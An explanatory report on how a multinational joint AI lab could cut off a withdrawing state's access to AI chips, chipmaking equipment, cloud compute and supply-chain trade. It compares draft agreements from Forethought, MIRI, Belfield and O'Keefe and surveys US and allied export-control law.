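# Making withdrawal from a joint AI lab cost a state its chips, cloud access and place in the supply chain

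## What a joint AI lab is and what a departing state could lose

A joint AI lab is a project in which several governments fund, oversee and share the development of advanced AI. The idea draws on earlier ventures such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. Such a lab would need a way to keep its members, and one option is an automatic penalty that takes effect when a state withdraws unless the remaining members decide to stop it. The departing state would lose the right to buy advanced chips and the machines that make them, to rent computing power abroad, and to supply parts to the industry the members share. The harm would depend on how firmly a few countries control those inputs, and on how the departing state responds. If it could not import chips, it would have a strong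 reason to learn to make them.

Writers use the phrase "CERN for AI" to mean different things. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under that label, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. Some would test other people's models, some would secure computing capacity for Europe, and some would set up a public counterweight to the commercial labs. Others would have governments jointly build frontier models, the most capable models of their day, and only these projects are joint AI labs.

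Proposals for a joint AI lab differ mostly over who would belong. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a single facility with the sole legal right to train the most advanced models. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the two rivals should back one lab together. Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of what they call bridge powers in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a US-led coalition that includes several countries essential to making chips in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Membership limits the penalty for leaving, because a lab can withhold only what its members control.

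No joint AI lab is running yet, so no state has withdrawn from one. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. Initial funding totals more than €1 billion, and work should start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

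### Why a departure would worry the others

A government might leave after an election, after a quarrel over money or safety rules, or because it thinks it could do better alone. It might also come to fear the lab. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) lists as one drawback of a global AI project that, if it succeeded, it could become powerful compared with any single signatory.

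Whatever its reason for leaving, a state takes know-how with it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power ("compute") as the three technical inputs to AI, and adds that all three depend on skilled people. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and many parties can use them at once, so the lab has no practical way to take them back. Sharing them is also much of the reason to join. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat's founding members got free access to all its inventions and technical data, and members of an AI lab would presumably want something similar.

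A lab can guard some of this. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) cites the highest-security biological laboratories as a precedent for running such a lab, and discusses ways to prevent leaks. Forethought suggests encrypting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and giving each founding member only part of the key, so that nobody could unlock the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. That would stop a departing state from taking a finished model, but its engineers would still know what they had learned from building one.

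With that knowledge, a departing state could start a rival programme. Forethought thinks one way governments could win a share in an American project is by threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European planemaker. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do.) According to Forethought, European governments considered a similar threat in the 1960s, to build their own satellite system, but gave it up because their technology was not good enough. A state that left a joint AI lab after working in it for some years would at least have more of the knowledge it needed than they did.

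A withdrawal also affects the members who stay. If one state is racing ahead on its own, the rest have less reason to keep to a slower shared pace, and some may leave too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two rivals who have agreed to limit AI. Each is tempted to defect and gain a lead, but if the other detects the defection, it can abandon the agreement at once, and both are back in the race. That prospect discourages the first defection, though less so when a state can prepare in secret and build up a lead before the other catches up. An open withdrawal gives the remaining members more warning than secret preparation would, but it also gives them an example to follow.

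### How an AI chip gets made

Members can refuse to sell hardware to a state that leaves, though they cannot take back what it has learned. Sastry and colleagues describe chips as excludable because they are physical objects, which a seller can withhold from a buyer much more easily than data or algorithms. They add that a few firms dominate several of the steps in making chips.

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia first design a chip using specialised software. They lay out tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and the wiring between them. This produces a set of files with a pattern for each layer of the chip. Many design companies own no factory and send the files to a firm that makes chips for others, such as TSMC in Taiwan.

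Lithography puts a chip's patterns onto silicon. A mask maker copies each layer of the chip's design onto a plate called a mask. A lithography machine then uses light to project a shrunken image of the mask onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Finer patterns need light of shorter wavelength. For the finest layers of the most advanced chips, manufacturers use machines from the Dutch company ASML that project extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

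Lithography only draws the pattern, and other steps turn it into a circuit. Machines etch away unwanted material, lay down thin films of metal and insulator, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and check for defects. The wafer then goes back to the lithography machine for its next layer, and the cycle repeats dozens of times over a few months. A chip factory therefore needs many kinds of equipment, and lacking one kind can stop production. It also needs spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers who know the machines.

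Meanwhile, a different factory makes the memory. An AI processor does arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers, so with ordinary memory alone it would spend much of its time idle. High-bandwidth memory reduces this problem. It consists of thin memory chips stacked and joined by vertical connections, so far more data can move at once. A packaging plant then cuts the processors out of the wafer, sets each one beside several memory stacks on a base with very fine wiring, and seals and tests the result. "AI chip" usually means this whole package.

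Server makers mount the packaged chips on boards, and a data-centre operator links thousands of these chips with fast networks so that they can train one model together. The operator also supplies electricity and cooling. It may use the compute itself or rent it to customers, who can be in another country.

A stage of this chain is a chokepoint if one or a few suppliers control it and buyers cannot quickly replace them. The country with legal authority over a chokepoint is a holder state, as the Netherlands is for ASML's machines.

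### The four losses

Tying membership of a lab to trade in chips is a form of issue linkage, making benefits in one area depend on conduct in another. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on the ozone layer, worked partly this way. Its parties agreed to cut their use of certain chemicals and to restrict trade in them with countries that stayed out. Linkage is attractive for a joint lab because the threat of losing a vote and a share of the results may not deter a state that has decided it can do without them. Trade in chips gives the other members something more to withhold. But linkage also turns a dispute about the lab into a dispute about trade, which harms companies with no part in the lab.

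A state that left would most obviously lose access to new AI chips. This would first affect its AI developers and cloud companies, and its government if it buys chips for public supercomputers or defence. Chips already in the state's data centres would keep working, so the loss would start small and grow as those chips aged and other countries' chips improved. Members could speed this up only if they had some kind of remote control over the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, includes the option of a lock in every new chip that requires continuing approval from several parties. Those parties could withhold approval from a state that withdrew.

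A ban on chipmaking equipment would not affect a departing state without chip factories until it tried to build some to replace the chips it could no longer buy. A state that already had factories would feel the loss of servicing sooner, because its machines would gradually work less well without parts and maintenance. Sastry and colleagues list "decoupling" among the things that controls on compute encourage, along with diversion and evasion. A state decouples by producing its own chips, equipment and materials instead of importing them. Withholding equipment makes this slower and more expensive, but also gives the state another reason to try.

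A departing state could lose rented compute and hosted models much sooner, because a provider only has to close an account. Developers who rent their compute would lose the means to train models. Banks, hospitals, software firms and ministries that rely every day on a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and is used over the internet, would have to find another or do without. The loss of hosted models would probably affect the most people who had no say in the decision to leave.

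Fourth, the leaver could lose customers. If its companies make lenses, chemicals, memory or machine parts for the members' chip industry, the penalty would shut them out of that market, and their owners and workers would bear the cost. The members would also have to find another supplier, which could take years if the leaver is a holder state. Forethought's list of threats includes supply-chain countries refusing to sell EUV machines and other essential equipment to the United States, so some members could respond to a penalty by withholding supplies themselves.

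Governments can already do much of this through export controls, which are national rules that require a government licence before listed goods, software or services go abroad. The exporting company applies to its own government, and an agency approves or refuses the licence. In the United States that agency is usually the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. For AI chips, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists the grounds for a decision as the chips' technical specifications, the buyer's identity, the intended use and the number of chips. A joint lab could not issue these licences unless governments gave it the power to do so. Governments could also agree on a shared list of countries to control, an option in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that would in effect require a licence from an international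 authority. Without such a transfer of power, officials in Washington, The Hague and elsewhere would still have to act before an "automatic" penalty took effect.

### Breach and lawful exit

A state breaches an agreement when it breaks a rule that still binds it, for instance by secretly training a model the agreement forbids. A state exits lawfully when it follows the agreement's withdrawal clause by giving notice and leaving after the notice period ends. Many treaties have such a clause because governments are reluctant to bind themselves permanently.

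The difference between a breach and a withdrawal matters if the penalty is meant to be automatic. Before a breach can be punished, somebody has to investigate and judge it, and the accused state may deny everything. A withdrawal needs no investigation because the departing state announces it in writing, and that notice can trigger the penalty. But a state that withdraws has done nothing wrong, so the loss is easier to defend as a condition every member accepted on joining than as a punishment.

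Under the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a withdrawing state must give up its large clusters of AI chips under supervision during a 12-month period, however well it has behaved. Separately, the other parties may take "Protective Actions" against a state that has already left if credible evidence indicates that it is working towards superintelligence.

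A state that leaves a joint AI lab could lose a benefit of membership or face a sanction. It is under a sanction if it ends up with less access to chips than a state that never joined, and has only lost a benefit if its access is the same. In Forethought's plan, the ability to buy frontier chips is a benefit of membership, so a state would lose it automatically by leaving.

That arrangement works only if outsiders in general cannot buy the chips. Many can at present, and a government that bought them freely before the lab existed would probably regard losing access as a sanction, whatever the treaty called it. If outsiders could still buy chips and only former members could not, joining would put a government's access at risk, and a cautious government might decide never to join.

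### What there is to go on

Nobody has tested this penalty, so all the evidence about it is indirect. Draft agreements and existing law show what governments might take from a departing state and by what legal route, but not whether they would do it. Economic models can show when a threat to cut off supply is worth carrying out, given assumptions about what each side loses. Measurements of the supply chain give some idea of how long a buyer could manage without new supplies.

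The closest thing to a test of this penalty is the series of restrictions since 2022 on chips, and later on cloud services and models. China has been the main target, and economists have studied how its firms responded. These cases can show how quickly a cut-off does harm and whether the target starts making its own replacements. They are much weaker evidence about deterrence, because China never belonged to a joint lab and so could not have kept its chips by staying in one. States that lost their place in other joint technology projects are more like a state leaving the lab, but there are few such cases and the technologies were different.

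## What draft agreements say about states that leave or stay out

Four proposals describe what a state would lose by leaving an AI agreement or staying outside it. Only Forethought's draft treaty of January 2026 is for a joint AI lab. The other three are an agreement to halt work on superintelligence and two schemes for selling chips only to states that regulate AI, but they involve much the same loss of hardware. The proposals differ in what triggers the loss, what the state loses, who decides, how quickly it happens and how the state gets back in.

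### Leaving Forethought's project

Forethought describes a project that nine countries would found. Five already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making chips. More countries could join by buying shares. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project unless it gave permission. In return, they would get a say in its decisions and profits in proportion to their investment, and they would be allowed to buy frontier chips, meaning Nvidia's H100 or anything better.

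A country outside the project could still be "in good standing" if it showed that it had not tried to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual calculations) without permission, and if it refrained from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. It could then pay to use the models the project releases, trade in AI products and collect a small share of the profits, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that lost this status would lose all of these benefits and any other AI-related trade.

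The draft has no withdrawal clause, notice period or rule about a departing state's shares. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* quotes, a state generally cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A member can also leave if all the parties agree. Forethought presents the draft as work in progress, so the omission may be an oversight. The treaty is also meant to be temporary, so an unhappy member might wait for negotiations on the permanent arrangement, which is to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

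A member that left would presumably become an ordinary non-member and immediately lose the right to buy frontier chips, with no vote needed. It would probably also lose its own votes and its investor's share of the profits, though it could argue that it still owned the shares it had paid for. It would keep the benefits of good standing for as long as it met the conditions, so a government that left over money and had no wish to build frontier models could keep its banks and hospitals connected to the project's models. If it left instead to build a rival, it would put that access at risk as soon as it tried to train too large a model.

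A state that left could rejoin fairly easily. The project is open to any country willing to invest and follow the rules, and rejecting such an applicant takes two-thirds of the votes. The returning state would have to buy shares again, if any were still on sale, and a former founder might have less influence than before.

Taiwan is a weak point in Forethought's proposal because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips there, and the treaty would not bind Taiwan unless it joined. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part. Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps getting its shares at a discount in exchange for providing chip factories. Forethought would ask non-members to promise not to supply countries that are not in good standing, but that promise would not cover a state that left the project and kept its good standing. To stop Taiwan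 from selling chips to such a state, the founders would have to rely on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

### What 52% of the vote does

Votes in the project are proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them, and later members could buy up to 23%. The remaining 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it in equal parts and half according to population. Deciding whether a non-member is in good standing and enforcing the project's agreements both count as major decisions, which require two-thirds of the votes under the draft treaty. Forethought's main proposal also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

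If every share carries a vote, the other members could not penalise the United States, even acting together. The United States would have 52% of the votes, leaving them with 48%, almost 19 percentage points short of the 66.7% they need. They would fall short even though the eight other founders would meet the requirement for six founders.

On this count, the United States can block any penalty but needs other members' votes to impose one. With all eight of the other founders, it has 52 + 15 = 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point more than it needs to penalise another state. If that state is a founder and still has its votes, the United States also needs support from later members.

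However, companies can buy part of the 23%, and their shares carry no vote. The 10% for countries in good standing may not carry one either, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The American fraction of the vote rises as the number of voting shares falls, and it reaches two-thirds when 78% of all shares carry a vote (52/78 = 2/3). If the 10% has no vote, companies would only have to buy 12 percentage points of the 23% for the American fraction to reach two-thirds.

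Under the draft treaty, the United States might be able to declare another country out of good standing by itself when the project starts. Later members would buy their 23% in stages, so the voting shares would total at most 77 points before the first sale. The United States would hold 52 of them, or at least 67.5%. Under the main proposal, it would still need five other founders to agree.

The draft does not settle whether the United States would keep its 52% of the votes after leaving. If it kept them, it could block the penalty for its own departure. If it lost them, 32 of the remaining 48 points would be enough to impose a penalty. A clause ending a state's votes on the day it gives notice would fix this, though it might also make the United States less willing to join. Forethought gave the United States a majority because it assumes that the country would not accept less influence and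 could otherwise dominate AI alone.

### Kill switches and split model weights

Since the other founders cannot outvote the United States, Forethought gives them physical ways to stop it from taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The data centres would have kill switches accessible to the leaders of every founding member. Using a switch would not require a vote, and the draft sets no minimum number of governments, so perhaps one could act alone. If so, the switches would be a strong deterrent, but any of nine governments could also shut down the project over an unrelated dispute.

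The split key for the model weights has a similar purpose. In the newsletter version of the proposal, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the suggested method is Shamir's secret sharing. To require six founders out of nine, a computer picks a random polynomial of degree five:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The key is the number s, and each founder receives the value of the polynomial f at a different point. Any six founders can combine their values to determine f and recover s, so the United States would need five others to unlock a model. Five founders together learn nothing about the key, because every possible s fits their values equally well. This is exact because the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime.

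This protects a model in storage much better than one in use. A data centre needs the weights in usable form to run or train a model, and a government that seized the building during that time might get them, which would leave the kill switches as the main protection.

Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and offers a milder version. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips, and could destroy its own chips if it thought others were breaking the agreement. If ownership matched location, the other founders could destroy half the computing power, and the United States would keep the rest.

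Both versions apply only to the project's own machines and models, so they would not stop the United States from buying new chips. The Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and German governments might be able to make that harder by withholding equipment and materials, but they would do so under their own laws, outside the project's voting rules.

### Giving up hardware on the way out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, wants much harsher terms for departing states. It thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its draft of November 2025, would therefore halt work towards superintelligence. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the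 agreement by consensus, and a technical body would track the world's AI chips. The agreement would not set up a joint AI lab, although the draft suggests a cautious, globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

Under Article VI, the technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties and refuse sales to non-parties. Non-parties would also need its authorisation to buy other advanced chips, a category that starts at the 28-nanometre generation and so includes many chips with no connection to AI. They could still rent AI chips located in member countries, because inspectors would be monitoring them. The drafters mention bans on renting chips and on using hosted models as further steps. Elsewhere, MIRI suggests import bans on AI services from countries that stay out.

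Chipmaking equipment gets stricter treatment than chips. Even a sale between two parties to the agreement needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which has to consider the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or withdraw. The rule is stricter because AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing them for many years. The drafters worry especially about a country that joins, builds up its own chip supply chain and then leaves. A joint lab could have the same problem if membership gave a state the equipment it needed to withstand the penalty for leaving. The rule could also impose part of the loss before a state withdraws, since a government that talked about leaving might no longer be able to buy lithography machines.

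The Council could also limit the number of AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would allow states to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but would prevent a party from stockpiling chips that would let it develop superintelligence sooner after withdrawing. Without such a limit, a state that planned to leave a joint lab could first buy a few years' worth of chips.

Article XV lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement have endangered its supreme interests, a standard formula in arms control treaties. During the 12 months' notice, it must give up its advanced chipmaking equipment and large chip clusters, either by moving them to a place under control that the Executive Council approves or by making them permanently inoperable. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.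 A well-funded university laboratory has roughly that much, so the rule applies to far more than the big data centres.

A state that never joined could not buy new chips, but in practice it would keep the ones it had unless someone took action against it. A state that left would have to give up even the hardware it owned before the agreement existed. The drafters say these terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

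The notice period is also long, though not unprecedented. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year, the Chemical Weapons Convention 90 days, and New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, required three months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months for an agreement that limits AI training. It considers a case in which a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so the signatories should be free to respond by the time the newcomer has built one. MIRI wants a longer period because the remaining members need time to make sure that the leaver's hardware is gone.

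The exit terms also create an incentive to stay and cheat. A party that withdraws must give up its hardware, but if a party breaks the rules, the Council may order extra monitoring, require it to give up hardware or call for sanctions. A government that wanted more freedom might therefore do better to remain a member and stop cooperating. Russia did something like this when it suspended its participation in New START without withdrawing. A joint lab with an automatic penalty for leaving would need to decide when a member that has stopped taking part counts as having left.

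If the United States or China withdrew, it could use the Council's consensus rule to block any destination for its own chips, because nothing in Article XV removes a departing state's seat during the notice year. Making the chips inoperable on site would also require its cooperation. If it refused, the other parties would have to rely on Protective Actions under Article XII, which any of them could take alone. They would normally start with trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and use cyberattacks or military strikes only as a last resort.

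The drafters propose locks that would stop new chips from running without several states' approval. They also offer two optional additions for parties that worry about withdrawals. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut off the other's. Parties could also place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

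All three measures would make the penalty depend less on the departing state's cooperation. Hosting in third countries would need the least new technology, but a government would have to trust the host country, which would have to be willing to anger a great power.

Article XV has no provision for a state that wants to return after leaving. The state would presumably have to join again like any other non-party, and by then it might have destroyed its chips and factories. It would need the Council's consensus to replace the factories, and the Council might well expect a state that had left once to leave again.

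### Chips in return for regulation

Two proposals from 2024 would make a state's access to chips depend on how it regulates AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) presents the more detailed one, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI and monitor whether states met them. Participating countries would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to a state that had not passed the agency's checks.

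Belfield also proposes a joint AI lab, which the United States would lead with its allies and leading companies. He counts access to chips as a reason to join, but under the Secure Chips Agreement the export ban depends on whether a state meets the agency's standards. A state could apparently leave the lab, keep its regulations up to those standards and go on buying chips. This rule would do little to hold a lab together, but it would be easier to justify than a penalty for leaving as such, because a state that left would lose its chips only if it became a danger to others.

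Belfield's proposal is also clearer than the others about how a state can regain access. If the state comes into compliance, the participating countries can reassess it and resume sales. Belfield would limit the ban to the best AI chips and the very advanced equipment needed to make them. He estimates that those chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so his ban would affect far less trade than MIRI's rule, which covers everything at 28 nanometres and below.

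Belfield thinks chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months, while MIRI would limit chip production partly to prevent stockpiling. Both could be right, because old chips are a poor way to keep up with the leading companies, but enough of them could still train a dangerous model. A joint lab's members would have to decide whether they were more worried about a state that left becoming a strong competitor or a careless developer.

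According to Belfield, such a ban would encourage smuggling, research into methods that need less computing power, and decoupling through domestic supply chains. He thought in 2024 that full domestic replacement was years if not decades away. He also expects resentment from countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many AI chips but did not then have effective regulation of frontier AI. China could object too, although the agreement would give it a way to regain access, which existing export controls do not.

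*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) had proposed a similar bargain two months earlier. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and cooperate to stop outsiders from undermining either commitment. A state that did not comply would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier AI hardware and software. The controls could also cover large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. O'Keefe wants formal procedures to restrain the more powerful members, but does not say how many members would have to vote for an expulsion.

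O'Keefe also warns that sharing computing power and model weights among members could backfire, because a state could take them and then defect. Whatever members share therefore has to be useful to the recipient but still safe if the recipient leaves. Forethought's split key is one attempt at this. China is trying to build its own chip industry, and O'Keefe thinks that if it succeeds, the arrangement would be much weaker unless China were a member.

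### Would a great power accept such terms?

A reader commenting on *New Report* (Barnett, Scher and colleagues, 2025), which announced MIRI's draft, asked why any superpower would permanently sign away power. The reader recalled that after the Second World War the Soviet Union rejected a plan for the United States to hand its nuclear weapons to the United Nations. The reader also asked what would bring in the first members before the agreement had international backing. If China proposed it, for instance, the United States could accuse China of trying to slow the United States down.

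One of the drafters replied that the team had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and little confidence in the ones it had written, and that governments would negotiate them heavily. But he thought the objection did not account for how the alternative would look if leaders were seriously worried about superintelligence. Refusing to sign, or leaving later, would not be very attractive then, because a country that joined could get chips to run existing AI models, while one that stayed out would either get no chips or risk having others disrupt its work.

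Denying chips to states that stay out works well on a country that has to buy them from members, but less well on the two founders. Until the United States and China form the coalition, nobody can deny them chips, and American companies design most of them anyway. The founders would have to sign mainly out of fear. MIRI thinks a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could suddenly produce the political will. It also proposes reaching the agreement in stages, starting with a joint promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

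Even then, a government's reason for accepting the exit terms may be gone by the time they apply, because a government that withdraws has probably changed its mind about the danger or about what it stands to gain. The drafters admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear treaty. A great power would be even harder to punish and could refuse to hand over its chips. Forethought's draft has the same weakness, because the United States can block any vote against itself and might never agree to the kill switches. Terms like these would probably constrain the United States, whose departure would do the most harm, much less than a middle-sized member that depends on the others for chips.

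The table compares the terms of the four proposals.

| Proposal | What triggers the loss | What the state loses | Who decides | How fast | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Leaving or staying out, for chips; unauthorised large training runs or aggression, for the rest | Frontier chips, then hosted models and AI trade | No vote for chips; two-thirds of votes for the rest | No notice period | Buy shares again, unless two-thirds of votes go against it |
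| MIRI | Withdrawing or staying out | New chips and equipment; a leaver also gives up existing clusters and equipment | Automatic duty on the leaver; Executive Council approves where the hardware goes | 12 months' notice | No special route |
| Belfield | Not meeting the agency's standards | Large purchases of the best AI chips | Participating states, with the agency's monitoring | No timetable; the effect grows as chips age | Comply and be reassessed |
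| O'Keefe | Not complying with shared safety rules, then expulsion | Frontier AI hardware and software, possibly cloud computing | Members, with no stated voting rule | No timetable | No special route; open to most states that accept the terms |

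## How law could make the loss automatic

National officials and companies would have to carry out whatever terms a joint lab adopted. Suppose a member state gives notice that it is leaving while one of its cloud companies is waiting for servers with Nvidia chips that TSMC made in Taiwan. Stopping the delivery would take several steps, and at each one somebody could let the servers through.

### From the notice to the refused shipment

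The departing government sends its notice to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's official text. The treaty has to fix the day the penalty starts. If the penalty starts on the day of the notice, the state has little time to stockpile chips, but it loses access while it is still a member and has to obey the rules. If the penalty starts at the end of the notice period, the state has months to buy chips. The members could also disagree about whether the state has left, for instance if a new government disowns its predecessor's notice. A depositary normally passes notices on without ruling on them, so the members would have to settle this themselves.

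Each holder state then needs a rule in its own law that forbids the sale or requires a licence for it. A government can write that rule in advance, to cover any former member, or wait until a member leaves. If it waits, the decision falls to ministers who may have a trade deal or an alliance to protect.

Even with a rule in force, officials still have to decide to refuse a licence. An export agency reviews applications under a stated policy, which can range from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial, and it can usually make exceptions. In the United States, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review applications, and a disagreement can go up to the president.

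Exporters refuse many orders themselves, so no official ever reviews them. An exporter has to classify its product, check the buyer and ask how the buyer will use the product. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) describes a Chinese complaint that traders may need as many as 29 steps to work out their duties under American rules. Depending on how cautious a company is, it may refuse more or fewer orders than the law requires.

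Customs officers mostly see the exporter's paperwork. They can hold a shipment that lacks a licence, but they may miss one that is falsely described or routed through a third country. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

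### What American law allows

The main American statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the government restrict exports to protect national security, further its foreign policy or fulfil its declared international obligations. A joint lab's treaty could create such an obligation, so Congress might not have to pass a new law before the United States could cut off chip exports to a state that left.

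The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules. In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sorted them into four kinds (*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). Some apply to listed goods, some to buyers named on BIS's Entity List, some to particular uses, such as making advanced chips, and some to services that American people and companies provide.

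BIS also sorts countries into groups, and a rule can apply to a whole group. Group D:5 consists of countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS can also name individual countries in a rule, which would make more sense than adding Canada to Group D:5 for leaving a joint lab. In November 2026 it began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS cited the risk that chips would be diverted. It could impose the same requirement on a country that left the lab, even one on good terms with Washington.

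This can happen quickly, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for making regulations. The November rule took effect on the day it was published, with 60 days for public comment afterwards. But BIS can undo a rule just as fast, and American policy on selling chips to China has changed direction several times since 2022. The decision also may not be the agency's own. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the announcement by BIS (2026).

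Congress could remove some of this discretion. In early December 2026, it was preparing to add three chip bills to its annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, Faisal reports. A similar statute could require BIS to refuse licences to any former member of a joint lab.

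The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad. If a foreign factory uses American technology or software, or equipment derived from them, its products can need a BIS licence even if no American company sells them and they never enter the United States. TSMC makes AI chips with American equipment, so a shipment from Taiwan to the leaver could need permission from Washington as well as Taipei. A foreign company that ignores the rule risks fines and the loss of the American technology it depends on. The version for AI chips applies to destinations worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule did not change this.

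BIS went further with chipmaking equipment in December 2024. Its rule covers foreign-made machines that contain any American-origin chip, including a chip made with American machines. CSIS concludes that this definition makes effectively every chip on earth American. But BIS exempted shipments from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries, and wanted those countries to apply their own controls.

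The United States could therefore enforce much of the penalty alone. If the United States itself left, it would keep all these powers, and the other members would have to rely on much weaker laws.

### What the other holder states can do

Most allied governments built their export controls around international agreements meant to stop the spread of weapons. The broadest is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of military and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). Adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. The arrangement also rules out measures directed against any particular state. It would therefore be nearly useless for penalising a state that left the joint lab.

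CSIS finds that the allies generally have some power under their own laws to go beyond these lists, but their powers are narrower than the American ones. None has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and their controls on end uses mostly cover weapons and military purposes.

The Netherlands controls exports under the European Union's dual-use regulation. Article 9 lets a member state require licences for goods the regulation doesn't list, on grounds of public security or human rights. The Dutch government used it in June 2023 to require licences for advanced chipmaking equipment, and has since extended the rule to more of ASML's lithography machines and to some measuring and inspection equipment. The government could refuse a licence for sales to a non-EU state that had left the lab, though it would have to explain why the sale threatened public security.

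Germany can use Article 9 too. Its Foreign Trade and Payments Act also lets the government block an individual transaction to avert a danger, but such an order lapses after six months unless a regulation replaces it. In November 2025 the EU added some chipmaking equipment and advanced chips to the list that all its members apply. CSIS had pointed out that the EU could not require its members to control that technology, and the additions fill part of that gap.

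None of this works well if the leaver is in the EU. Member states sell most dual-use goods to one another without export licences, because they share a single market. If Germany left the lab, the Netherlands could stop ASML from delivering a machine to Dresden only under a public-security exception that could survive a challenge in the EU's courts. Germany could also veto EU sanctions, which require unanimity. Forethought's plan has both countries as founders, so the penalty might not work between two of the states that matter most for chipmaking.

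Japan used its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act to add 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export licensing list in 2023. It can also change a whole country's status by cabinet order. It removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners this way in 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, and restored it in 2023. The same procedure could make exports to a state that left the lab slower and less certain. Japan's list of restricted buyers would be less useful, because it covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

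South Korea has shown that it can single out countries under its Foreign Trade Act. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it began requiring licences to export goods to Russia and Belarus even if no international control list covered them, and more than a thousand such items now need one. It could presumably require licences for high-bandwidth memory bound for a state that left the lab, though this would be a much bigger step to take against a peaceful trading partner.

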